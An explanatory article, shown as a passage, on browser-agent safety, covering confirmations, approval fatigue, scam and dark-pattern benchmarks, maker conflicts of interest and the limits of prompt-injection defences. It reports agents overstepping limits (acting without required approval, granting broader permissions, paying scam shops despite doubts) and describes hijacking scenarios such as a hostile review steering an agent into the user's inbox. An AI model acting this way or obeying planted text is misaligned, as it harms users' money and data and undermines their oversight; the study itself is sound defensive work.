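Some of these requests would be more reliable than others if a page hijacked the agent. Program code compares each address with the list of sensitive sites, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords, so the requests about sensitive sites and sign-ins don't depend on the model behaving correctly. Recognising a consequential action is harder, because almost any button on any site could trigger one. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and that Google is still working on the accuracy of the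 checks.

The user still has to judge whether the task requires the bank's site and whether the order is right. Leaving the last step to the user helps them check the order, because they see the shop's own checkout page, including any box the shop has already ticked, whereas a request for permission shows only what its designers chose to include.

Chrome also lists the agent's steps in a work log as they happen, and the user can pause the task, take over or stop it. These controls help only if the user is watching. Once the agent has paid, the user can use the log to understand a mistake but not to reverse it.

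### Dots and working while the user is away

OpenAI's dots depend more on permission given in advance, because they keep working when nobody is watching. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. The user gives a dot goals, defines what it can do on its own, and can set Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists action review and approvals among the controls.

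A good rule separates researching an option from committing the user to it. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, from December 2026, contrasts letting an AI find a better deal on an internet bill with letting it sign the user up with a new provider. The distinction is less clear for a free trial that requires a card number, or for a hotel booking that the user can cancel until Friday. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that dots can make travel arrangements, so they are likely to meet such cases often.

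The check before acting can catch an action that breaks a rule, but it can't enforce a preference the user never expressed. Six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed let people write permissions in ordinary language, so they don't have to learn a technical format. But rules written this way can be ambiguous, and in many systems a model has to interpret them and can get the meaning wrong.

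Confirmations are awkward for an agent that works overnight. If it finds a cheap fare at three in the morning, it can wait for approval and perhaps lose the fare, or buy the ticket under a general rule. A user who approves the purchase on a phone hours later may no longer remember what they asked for.

### Signed-out modes

Some products let the agent browse without access to the user's accounts. ChatGPT Atlas had a "logged out mode", in which the agent could act on pages but had no access to the user's credentials. Willison, who described the dual-model pattern, quoted an October 2025 statement by OpenAI's security chief. The security chief recommended this mode for any task that didn't require an account and called the signed-in mode most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites".

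Claude Cowork's built-in browser also starts signed out. For the earbuds errand, a signed-out agent could compare products and fill a basket, and the user could then sign in and pay. If the agent read a hostile review while signed out, it could not be tricked into opening the user's inbox.

Before each task, the user must decide which accounts the agent needs and which sites are trustworthy under this option. The advice about trusted sites is hard to apply because even the honest shop in variant A has a hostile review.

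### What the controls did in five products

Michael and Roesner tested the permission controls of five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They worked through each product as a user would, set permissions and checked whether the agent followed them.

| Product | Control over actions | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user approved every action covered by a permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
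| ChatGPT, agent mode | None found for its remote browser | No way to approve or deny actions |
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Some actions under "Needs approval" went ahead without a request |
| Claude Cowork | Requests for approval | No way to withdraw access to a folder within a session |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Requests for approval, or an optional automatic review | The review applied to every tool in a session or to none |

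The result for ChatGPT's agent mode is the most relevant to browsing. This mode could do the most on the web but gave its user the least say over its actions. In its remote browser, it took actions without asking, such as accessing Gmail, that required permission in the ordinary chat mode.

Claude's "Needs approval" setting was misleading in a different way. Claude created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A user who chose this setting would expect to be asked every time, even though the inference may well have been reasonable and a draft does little harm. No other setting guaranteed a request, so the only sure way to prevent unapproved use was to block the tool. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents can appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

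Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found that some had missing or deceptive options for revoking access. Developers may have since fixed some of these faults.

### How carefully people read requests

Even a control that works as labeled protects users only if they read its requests. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

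The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the requests were presumably harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports a better test. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

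Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with habituation and resembles what happened with browser certificate warnings.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on the same results, adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review would have added very little protection for so many interruptions.

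According to the same report, about 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own permission rules in advance. Of those, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had written rules with almost the same effect. Permission given in advance can therefore be as careless as approval given in the moment, and one careless rule applies to all later tasks.

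Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it was promoting auto mode. The testers also worked in a purpose-built environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

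The 13.6% figure should not be applied directly to shopping. Even a programmer can find a command hard to interpret, whereas almost anyone can understand a request to spend £300, but ordinary shoppers have no professional training in spotting what looks wrong. Slipping one wrong order into a series of correct purchases would test how much the easier wording helps.

### What people let agents share

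Wu and colleagues studied approval of data sharing in a paper published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They recruited 205 people in the US through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant used a site built for the study to train an imaginary personal assistant on tasks such as shopping, travel and banking.

Participants first answered five questions about which tools and data the assistant would need for a task. They then responded to 20 requests to share data. For each piece of data, they could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the requests included data the task did not require. Every request carried a warning that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, and the study began with questions about privacy to make participants more careful.

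No participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% were right for at least 90% of the pieces. Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

That last result suggests that giving people better information about what a task requires would not be enough. Some of the sharing was probably deliberate, since an unnecessary detail can be harmless. Participants shared the name of an office workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task did not need it. They were much more careful with data they recognised as sensitive, and wrongly withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of the cases where the task needed them. A real agent would have failed at those tasks or had to ask again.

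The scenarios were imaginary and no real data was at risk, so participants may have been less careful than in daily life. The warnings and privacy questions would have made them more careful. The study also concerned data rather than purchases, and its researchers decided which data each task needed.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts what a user would decide, based on that user's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time in the cases where it was most confident. Using it would spare users many requests. But the model learns from people's choices, including their mistakes, so if most users share too much, an agent that follows its predictions will too.

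### Fewer and better confirmations

These results are a strong argument against constant requests, but a weaker one against confirmations in general. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. They may have rejected many of those plans for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, people evidently do read and disagree when a request describes something they care about.

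An agent could leave routine clicks to automatic checks and ask only about actions with lasting effects. Containment designs such as SPIDES can help keep the number of requests low. Each request should describe the consequence of the action, such as "Pay £79 to this shop" rather than "click the button", so that the user has something to evaluate.

A page that misleads an agent can also influence how the agent words its confirmation request to the user. Software that the page can't reach should therefore write that request, using facts from the most reliable source. The browser can supply the shop's true address and the card the agent is about to use, and it can repeat the user's original request word for word. OpenAI's Safe Url can show the user the private data that opening a web address would send out.

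The item, the price and any later charges are harder to verify, because they normally come from the checkout page. A dishonest shop can lie about them, and even an honest one may state them only in small print. The company that processes the payment could in principle confirm the amount and whether the shop has asked to charge the card again.

Some actions may need more than a click to approve. Auto mode in Claude Code never approves an action that sends code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The extra effort makes it harder to approve something out of habit. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, even though human review did poorly in its own test.

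Fewer requests won't remove habituation completely. If 99 of a user's 100 purchases are correct (an invented figure), the user will probably have approved many good orders before seeing the bad one. Approval is also only as reliable as the user's knowledge, which is one reason people dispute whether confirming an action shifts legal responsibility to the user.

### The earbuds purchase with twelve confirmations and with one

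Suppose the purchase takes twelve steps, and the agent asks before each one, from opening the shop and typing in the search box to paying. The user would reach the 50th request during the fifth purchase. Anthropic measured the fall in attention within a single session, so it may be smaller when the purchases are days apart. But approving all twelve steps may save the user little effort compared with buying the earbuds themselves.

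In the other version, the agent works without interruption until it is ready to pay. The browser then shows one confirmation with the shop's name and address, the exact item, the total price and any recurring charges, beside the user's original request.

| What goes wrong | Confirmation at every step | One confirmation before payment |
|---|---|---|
| A: a review sends the agent to the user's inbox | The user sees an odd request to open their email | Nothing appears, because the agent isn't paying |
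| A: a review puts a different item in the basket | The click looks like any other | The wrong item appears |
| B: the shop is fake | The address appears among other requests | The address appears next to the price |
| C: the shop has ticked a subscription box | Nothing appears, because the agent leaves the box alone | The monthly charge appears |
| D: the agent picks last year's model | The name may appear in one request of twelve | The name appears beside the original request |

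Variant C shows why more confirmations don't always give more protection. The agent never clicks the subscription box, so an agent that asks before every click never asks about the subscription. The user sees "click the pay button" and approves. The single confirmation would show "£79 today, then £6 a month" (an invented charge) if the software finds the charge on the checkout page.

The single confirmation should catch variant D if the user knows which model they want. If the two names differ by one character, the software could mark the difference or show the year of release. A user who asked for "the new ones" and doesn't know the model's name would probably approve the order.

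To guard against the inbox theft in variant A, the agent needs to ask for separate confirmation before it sends private data to anyone. Chrome asks the user before sending a message, which would cover an email to the attacker but not necessarily private text that the agent types into an ordinary form. The user would still see only one request in a normal purchase, because an agent buying earbuds has no reason to send an email.

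Variant B remains the hardest for both versions. The confirmation can show the fake shop's real address, and it could add that the user has never bought anything there, but that is also true of every honest shop the first time someone uses it. A user who can't tell the fake shop from the real retailer will approve the payment, even though the agent asked for consent exactly as it should.

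## An agent that serves its user: scams, manipulative design, mistakes and conflicts of interest

Under this definition, a browser agent is safe if its user would endorse the outcome after seeing everything the agent saw. This requires the agent to serve the user faithfully, which involves more than security. In variants B, C and D of the earbuds purchase, no text hijacks the agent, and it may ask the user before it pays. The user can still receive nothing from a fake shop, be charged monthly, or get last year's earbuds.

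A site can cause such losses by misrepresenting what it is or by using a design that exploits inattention. The agent can also make a mistake on an honest page, and its maker may earn more if the agent chooses something the user wouldn't.

### Fake shops and other scams

Guardio's *Scamlexity*, published in August 2025, reports the best-known test of an agent on a fake shop. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, made an imitation Walmart shop with a single request to an AI website builder, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and paid without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but gave no count, so the test doesn't show how often Comet would pay a fake shop.

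Guardio also sent an email that posed as a message from a Wells Fargo investment manager and linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and helped the user fill in the fake login form. A person who read the email might have noticed that it came from a ProtonMail address, but Comet's user saw only the login page. The page probably looked more trustworthy because their own assistant had opened it.

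In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites, mostly from reported cases, along with 53 legitimate sites, and gave agents running on six newer models ordinary errands on them. The share of scam sites where an agent took the final harmful step, usually a payment, ranged from 11% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For shops that take the money and deliver nothing, the average was 31%. The agents completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding scams simply by refusing to buy things.

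The agents went ahead on 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but on only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers have probably trained models more heavily to resist phishing, and a request for a password looks more suspicious than a checkout page.

In 45% of the cases where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner for a rental, then paid it, although the site's terms showed that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often argued that the same request did not authorise the site's terms. Their reading is surely right, since a person who allows up to £80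 for earbuds has not agreed to an £80 fee for something else.

When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether each site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The question may have made them suspicious, so this doesn't prove they recognised the scams while paying. But the models rarely investigated, visiting an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived. Two of the models had explicit permission to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs.

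Adding a sentence to the user's request that warned the agent of possible scam sites cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points across three models, but it also cut the completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 100 errands takes the agent to a scam shop. Over 10,000 errands, the warning would prevent about 24 scams and stop about 297 legitimate purchases, or roughly twelve for each scam prevented. Many people would accept that trade, because a failed errand usually wastes a few minutes and a scam can cost hundreds of pounds.

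The real rates could be higher or lower than in these tests. Fraud often becomes visible only after payment, so the researchers made sure that each site showed at least one sign of it beforehand, adding one to about half of the sites. Fake shops outside the tests may show none. However, the agents ran without the blocklists and confirmations that products include, and several of the models were their makers' cheaper ones. No people took the same test for comparison.

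The agents also started on the scam site, so the test did not measure whether they would have chosen it from a page of search results. Users can realistically reach a scam site through search. Wu and colleagues document a 2026 case in which the top sponsored listing on Google led to a fake shop for the supermarket Aldi offering a television on wheels. Google's AI summary correctly stated that Aldi did not sell one.

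### Pre-ticked boxes, false urgency and hidden costs

Manipulative designs, also called dark patterns, steer people into choices they did not intend, such as paying for an extra that the shop has already selected. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added such designs to 55 live websites, mostly shops, and compared five agents with 29 people. Most of the people believed the designs were part of the original sites.

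| Design | Avoided by people | Avoided by the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake signs of popularity | 90.9% | 92.6–93.9% |
| Pop-up advertisements | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Pre-selected options | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Hidden costs or other information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| All nine designs tested | 67.5% | 62.4–68.3% |

The agents did about as well as the people overall. They did worse on pre-selected options, but the study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Its participants were also mostly young and well educated.

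*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a much wider gap. In 600 purpose-built tasks, manipulative designs steered six agents between 60% and 79% of the time, and people 31% of the time. On 100 examples copied from real websites, the figures were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. Several models appeared in both *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench*, so the results probably differ because the studies used different designs and counted different things as falling for one. For instance, fake signs of popularity steered agents in at least 60% of the relevant *DECEPTICON* tasks but in fewer than 8% of those in *SusBench*.

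Both studies found that people often miss additions they have to notice and undo. In *SusBench*, people failed to avoid pre-selected options 56% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, they were caught 55% of the time by a category of tricks that includes pre-ticked extras and fees added late in checkout. Agents did somewhat worse in most cases. A person who has an agent make the purchase in variant C therefore gives up their own attention, which was weak protection already.

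More reasoning did not reliably help agents resist manipulative designs. When Cuvin and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, the designs' success rate rose from 38% to 71%. In one task, a pop-up urged the shopper to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign that the product was worth buying. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family also fell for more of the designs, although the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks and may often have failed before a design could affect it.

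Written rules help agents resist some deceptive designs but not others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five agents on a mock shop that sometimes slipped an extra item into the basket or inflated the total by 20%. With only a general warning that sites might not be trustworthy, every agent that met either trick went ahead with the purchase. Explicit rules to check the basket and the total cut the failure rate for extra items to between 11% and 27%, but the rate for inflated totals stayed between 75% and 100%.

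The rules also lowered GPT-5.1's completion rate on tasks with an extra item from 53% to 9%, probably because they required it to stop when something looked wrong. The model sometimes removed the item and finished the purchase, which is what most users would want.

A spending limit gives little protection against the inflated total. If a pair of earbuds costs £65 and the shop adds 20% at the checkout, the total is £78, which is still under the user's £80 limit. But where the harness can read the prices from the page, ordinary code could add them up without a language model and compare the sum with the total before the agent pays.

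### Wrong items and excess permissions

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested agents on a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. The newest models at the time nearly always kept to a stated budget, colour or brand. They were less reliable when the right choice depended on a small difference that the request didn't mention. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time. Errors became rarer as the differences grew.

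These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may notice more. Even so, the pattern suggests that a user can prevent many cases of variant D by giving the exact model name, because agents follow stated requirements better than they guess unstated ones.

Completion rates for current models are a poor guide to how often an agent buys the wrong thing. *ScamWorld* counted a legitimate task as completed once the agent had taken the final action, such as paying. Real requests are also vaguer than test instructions, which makes it harder to decide whether an order is wrong.

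Agents can also do more than the user asked. A security expert told CBS News that personal agents might "decide to go beyond the scope" of their instructions. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of this by giving agents tasks that required a permission, such as access to photos or a location, and recording whether they granted the narrowest one sufficient for the task.

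GPT-6 Luna finished every task regardless of how the page presented the options, so a test that measured only completion would have given it a perfect score. But it chose the wrong permission in 12% of runs when the page presented the options neutrally, 36% when the page highlighted a broader permission, 54% when the page selected the broader option in advance, and 60% when the page did both.

When the page pre-selected the narrowest permission instead, GPT-6 Luna chose correctly every time. On pages that favoured broad permissions, asking the model to check its choice against the task raised its score to at least 98%. But on tasks that required two permissions, with both broad options highlighted and pre-selected, the self-check made no difference and the model was right in only 80% of runs. Adding a second check, by a model that read the options as text without seeing the page's design,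 raised this to 100%.

### Rankings, sponsors and the agent's maker

A shop's ranking and labels serve the shop as well as the shopper. To measure their influence, Allouah and colleagues randomly changed the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings, and recorded what three models bought. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *U*j that depends on these features. The probability that the agent picks the product is

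P(*j*) = exp(*U*j) / Σk exp(*U*k),

where the sum covers all eight products on the page.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplied the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen would have a 24% chance with the label. Price lowered the score by 1.623 times its natural logarithm, so the label could offset a price increase by a factor of e^(1.06/1.623), or about 1.92. A shop that gave the label to a £40 pair of earbuds could charge about £77, and the agent would be as likely to buy them as at £40 without the label.

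The label "Sponsored" made the models slightly less likely to choose a product: a 10% chance of being chosen would fall to between 8% and 9%. This is mildly reassuring, but sponsors also pay for better positions. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Different models favoured different positions, and after one update Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

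The agent in these experiments had no stake in the sale, but its maker often might. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and a company that takes commission earns money when its agent buys from a participating shop. A person using a search page can scroll past the sponsored results to see the others, but someone who delegates the purchase may see only the product the agent chose, and so is less likely to notice bias.

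There is less evidence on this kind of conflict, and most of it comes from chatbots. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. An AI that actively promoted sponsored e-books in conversation led many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. When people then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, the researchers found no significant drop in how many kept it, so this comparison did not show that the AI's influence left people worse off.

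An agent could also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. If it asks whether the user wants noise cancellation but never mentions battery life, it can narrow the choice to a sponsor's product without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation* studies this possibility, but only with simulated shoppers.

Users have some defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated them in twelve language models, and identifies harmful sponsored products as the exception that policy should address. But users have to know to ask, and many people use an agent because they don't want to compare products themselves.

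The maker may also profit from what the agent reads. An agent whose model runs on a company's servers has to send that company much of each page's content, including pages from the user's bank or doctor. Wang and colleagues note that a model on the user's own device would avoid this, but smaller local models did worse in their harder tests. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Perplexity's chief executive saw Comet partly as a way to collect data outside the company's own app, which could help it target advertising.

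A user might accept this in return for an agent that remembers their shoe size. But sellers value knowing what someone plans to buy and how much they will pay. Under the standard of faithful service, the maker shouldn't use data the agent gathered on an errand for anything the user would have refused.

### The browser as user agent

Web standards call a browser a "user agent" because it acts for a person online. Browsers have identified themselves to websites in a header of that name since the 1990s. *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), which Mark Nottingham wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in 2020, argues that the people who write internet standards should favour end users when interests conflict. It gives the browser as an example, because a site can show content and run code only within the limits the browser sets. It also concedes that a few browsers can't perfectly represent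 so many different people.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, ranks users' needs above those of site authors, and site authors' needs above those of browser makers. It also describes user agents' duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. A loyal user agent avoids self-dealing, which means serving its maker's interests at the user's expense.

A tester could check an agent for conflicts of interest by giving it the same request many times and randomly varying which product earns the agent's maker a commission. If the commission changes what the agent buys, the agent is disloyal to its user, even if every product is decent. Allouah and colleagues used the same method to test the effect of shops' labels. Outsiders would find it hard to run the commission test because they can't normally see or change a company's commercial arrangements.

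Loyalty helps less against the other sources of harm, because a perfectly loyal agent can still be fooled by a fake shop or order the wrong earbuds. The history of browsers also suggests that companies will interpret the duty loosely, since browser makers have long taken money from search companies to make their search engines the default. Neither document binds companies that make agents, and their legal duties are a separate question.

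### Losses the user would not have accepted

One objection to defining safety as faithful service is that "safe" would then mean no more than "good". If an agent buys decent earbuds but misses a pair that sounds slightly better, the user might not endorse the choice, but it would be odd to call the agent unsafe. If every imperfect purchase counted as a safety failure, the standard would also be useless for comparing agents or deciding what to fix first.

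A second problem is that an agent can meet the definition and still lose the user's money. If nothing on a fake shop's pages shows that it is fake, a user who saw everything the agent saw would have paid too.

A narrower version deals with both. An agent is safe if it does not cause its user to lose money, private data or access, or to take on a commitment, when the user would have refused given what the agent saw or could easily have checked. Slightly worse sound does not count as such a loss. A fake shop that the agent could not have detected does cause a loss, but the agent is not at fault, and someone else has to prevent the loss or cover it. The agent fails if a quick search would have turned up complaints about the shop. The *ScamWorld* agents that never looked at another site might have failed in this way.

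The narrower version also classifies the experimental results sensibly. Granting access to a whole photo library when one picture would do counts as a loss even if the task succeeds. A preference for the top row counts only when it leads the agent to pay noticeably more or buy something the user would have rejected. Choosing the sponsored e-books would probably not count, because the people who chose them were not significantly more willing to give them up for a dollar. The AI in that experiment could still have been disloyal, so loyalty needs to be tested separately.

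Testers can estimate what a user would have refused by showing people the full record of a purchase, including the offers the agent passed over, and asking whether they would have stopped it. People would disagree about small amounts, and some would change their minds after learning how the purchase turned out, so testers should ask before revealing the result. The answers would be most useful when the agent completes the task but also accepts something the user might have refused, such as an added warranty.

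### The earbuds purchase under this definition

Under variant A, faithful service includes resisting hijacking, because the user would refuse both the theft from their inbox and the different item in the basket. Variant A adds little to the earlier definitions on hijacking, except that it judges the agent by the user's loss rather than by whether the agent followed an instruction.

The agent failed in variant B if it skipped an easy check or ignored a warning sign that the shop was fake. An unfamiliar web address for a well-known retailer would be enough of a warning. Current models can often recognise such a shop when asked, so a separate check of the seller before payment should catch many of these cases.

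Variant C is the clearest failure. The agent could see the ticked box, the user asked only for earbuds, and almost nobody would want a monthly charge they didn't request. The agent should untick the box and carry on. If the shop makes the subscription a condition of the sale, the agent should ask the user.

Whether the user would have refused the purchase in variant D depends on what they wanted. Someone who wanted the new model for a particular feature would have refused last year's version at £74, while someone who only wanted decent earbuds might not mind. If the request named the model, the agent has failed even if the user doesn't mind. If the request was vague and the agent saw two versions with nearly the same name, it could have avoided the loss by asking which one the user meant.

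## Whether a browser agent can be made reliably safe

Sceptics about browser agents argue that no amount of engineering can rule out harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. A useful browser agent must read untrusted content.
2. No model separates its user's instructions from the data on a page without error.
3. A useful agent holds its user's authority.
4. Attackers adapt their attacks and repeat them.

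If all four are true, some hijacks will succeed and some of those will cause harm. The argument covers only hijacks, such as the one in variant A of the earbuds purchase. Fake shops, pre-ticked boxes and mistakes would cause losses even if the argument were wrong. Its conclusion is modest, because thieves also rob people who browse for themselves. Whether the harm should put anyone off using an agent depends on how often hijacks succeed, how much harm they do, and what people mean by "reliably".

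### Reading what strangers write

An agent choosing between two pairs of earbuds needs reviews, sellers' descriptions and search results, nearly all written by people its user doesn't know. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of seven agentic browsers, Firefox's agent was the least risky and also the least capable. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reported that there was no clear way to solve the problems without making the browsers less capable.

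One reply is that the system can use separate parts for reading and acting. SPIDES works this way, though it depends on websites to label their content correctly. Some tasks also need very little untrusted text. An agent that reorders the same contact lenses from the same shop every three months could work from a product number and a price. So the premise holds for open-ended tasks, but not for every useful task.

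### Telling instructions from data

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for this premise in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites used to insert visitors' text directly into commands written in SQL, a language for querying databases, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

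David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish instructions from data. They only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

Research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which Willison described in June 2026, supports this. They found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by the markers around it. Rewriting attack texts in another style without changing their meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Willison's examples show models breaking their own rules rather than hijacked browser agents, but both kinds of attack can exploit a model's mistakes about who wrote a text.

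*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a mathematical proof about a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if changing the form of untrusted text, but not its meaning, never changes the model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. The paper argues that a model can't guarantee this if it processes instructions and data through the same internal representations, as current language models do.

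Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from a representation whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible check would be wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the proof shows that untrusted text feeds into the model's decisions, and that a finite amount of training can't cover every way of encoding a text.

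Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the model's representations of requests and reviews overlap in the later stages, where it has combined each word with its context. Single words do overlap at first, since "the" has the same initial representation in both. The theorem also doesn't show how often errors happen, so the rate could be one in ten or one in a trillion. And the property it defines is different from safety, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy the definition.

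People who deny this premise for future models can point to the designs that Pant and colleagues exempt. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model, which interact only through a restricted channel. Another prevents untrusted text from influencing the parts that make decisions, and a third leaves those decisions to a program outside the model. But a page still has to affect what the agent does. If the earbuds have sold out, the agent should look elsewhere, and any channel that can carry a true "sold out" notice can also carry a false one. A new design might therefore stop planted instructions from hijacking the agent without protecting it from false information.

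### Holding the user's authority

Willison described his first success with a browser agent in December 2025. He couldn't remember how he had set up a sharing rule for part of his website, so he signed in to Cloudflare, the company that manages the site's traffic, and asked Claude in Chrome to find it. The agent needed access to his account to do this, and it found the answer in 1 minute 45 seconds.

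One objection is that the account in the same example could presumably change the settings, although the errand only required reading them. Read-only access would have been just as useful. Similarly, an agent that buys earbuds needs to pay once, but it doesn't need access to the user's inbox.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data. A prompt injection can still spoil an answer, but there are fewer ways for data to reach an attacker. The mode also makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief said it was "not meant for everyone". A useful agent needs some authority, but current products often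 give it far more than the task requires.

### Trying again after a failure

Chen and colleagues found that attackers succeed more often when they have an AI rewrite each failed injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits when such results alarm people.

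However, repeated attacks don't always succeed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and according to Willison none worked. If those emails had been a random sample of all attacks, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.05%. But attackers don't choose attacks at random, and Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still have succeeded.

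The flood of emails also led Google to suspend an account, which shows that mass attacks are easy to notice. David C recommends detailed logs because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures can give them away. The victim's logs won't show these failures if attackers practise on their own copy of a consumer product, but the company that runs the model could still notice them.

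### How repetition and scale add up

Suppose, as an invented figure, that each attack has a 1% chance of success. This is close to the 1.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser test with safeguards, though newer models have done better. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*.

That gives about 10% for ten attacks, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

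Large numbers of users have a similar effect even if no attacker tries twice. Suppose a company's users give their agents 200 million tasks a week and one task in 10,000 meets a hostile page (both figures are invented). At a 1% success rate, those 20,000 encounters would lead to 200 hijacks a week, or about 10,400 a year. If each person gives an agent ten tasks a week, there are 20 million users, and each has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of a hijack in a year. Many people might accept that risk for themselves, but the company would still have 200 new victims every week.

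Better training could cut the success rate to 0.1%, which would leave 20 hijacks a week. But attackers control the number of hostile pages, and if they put up ten times as many, the total would return to 200.

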